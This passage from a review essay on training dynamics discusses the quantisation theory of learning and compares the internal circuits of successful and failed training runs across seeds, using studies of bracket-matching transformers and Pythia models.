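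Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found that across 64 tasks of the same kind, each with two relevant bits, the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. They also dropped the assumption that frequency alone determines the order in which quanta are learned. In their version, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and the difficulty depends on what the network has already learned.

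In experiments with tasks that built on one another, networks learned the basic tasks first when the advanced ones were only slightly more common in the data. When the advanced tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently without building on the basic ones. On another task, which combined two parts, the loss fell to a plateau once the network had learned the first part and dropped again when it learned the second. The networks therefore acquired these abilities in stages, and the data partly determined the order.

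Odd-or-even tasks are a favourable test for the theory because a partial solution doesn't help with them, whereas in ordinary text it often does. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, loss on some tokens dropped at a single size, but on most tokens it improved at several. They suggest that predicting such a token takes several quanta, the theory's discrete units of learning. Gradual learning would produce the same pattern, and they acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. With only one run per size, even the sharp drops could have been noise.

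The quantisation model therefore shows that a smooth loss curve is no evidence against sudden changes inside the network, but it does not show that language models learn in discrete units. The model is compatible with the results on seeds if chance affects which quanta a network learns. Michaud and colleagues saw hints of this, since their results varied less regularly with network size than with the amount of data, possibly because of the starting weights.

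### Inside successful and failed runs

All these findings describe what models do, and models that fall into two groups by behaviour may not have two kinds of circuit. A failed run might contain no trace of the circuit, an unfinished version, or a complete one that another mechanism overrides. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to study training itself, points out that when someone finds a circuit in one model, we usually don't know whether it exists in a model with a different seed. Berti and colleagues want evidence of an internal mechanism before they accept that an ability is emergent, and they write that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have never been tested for one.

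The closest comparison so far is between runs that learned different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. During training, a model could succeed either by checking that the brackets were properly nested or by counting whether equal numbers opened and closed. The two rules give different answers on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but incorrect nesting. On such strings, most models clearly followed one rule or the other. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, which is another sign that some rules require a minimum capacity.

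Some models had attention heads that marked where the nesting went wrong. These heads were visible on the familiar strings, and models that had them usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some types had made the models worse at following the rule. A component's presence can therefore reliably distinguish two groups of runs even if the component doesn't cause the difference between them.

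Successful runs also differ from one another. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined five language models with the same design and training recipe but different seeds. For each model, it tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 attention heads that most influenced the indirect-object task. The models were equally accurate but used different circuits. So a difference between one successful run and one failed run means little by itself. Researchers need several of each to see whether the two groups differ by more than the successful runs differ among themselves.

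*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares eight language models trained with different seeds. Five reached similar quality, and three did clearly worse. The three failed models also differed internally from the successful ones, for example in how varied the activity in their early layers was. But they had failed at predicting text in general, so the comparison does little to explain why a model that predicts text well might lack one ability.

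Baherwani and colleagues came closer to examining the circuit for one ability, but they compared checkpoints from just before and just after a run acquired it, rather than comparing runs that acquired it with runs that didn't. Their patching would also be hard to apply across seeds, because head 5 in one run has no particular relation to head 5 in another.

Researchers could still look for heads with the same role. The small Pythia runs that never learned the repetition task are public, and so are runs of the same size that learned it. If the failed runs contain a previous-token head that was still strengthening when training ended, they were probably just slow. If they settled into another way of predicting the text early in training, and the parts of the missing circuit developed no further, that would be better evidence that the two groups had reached separate states.
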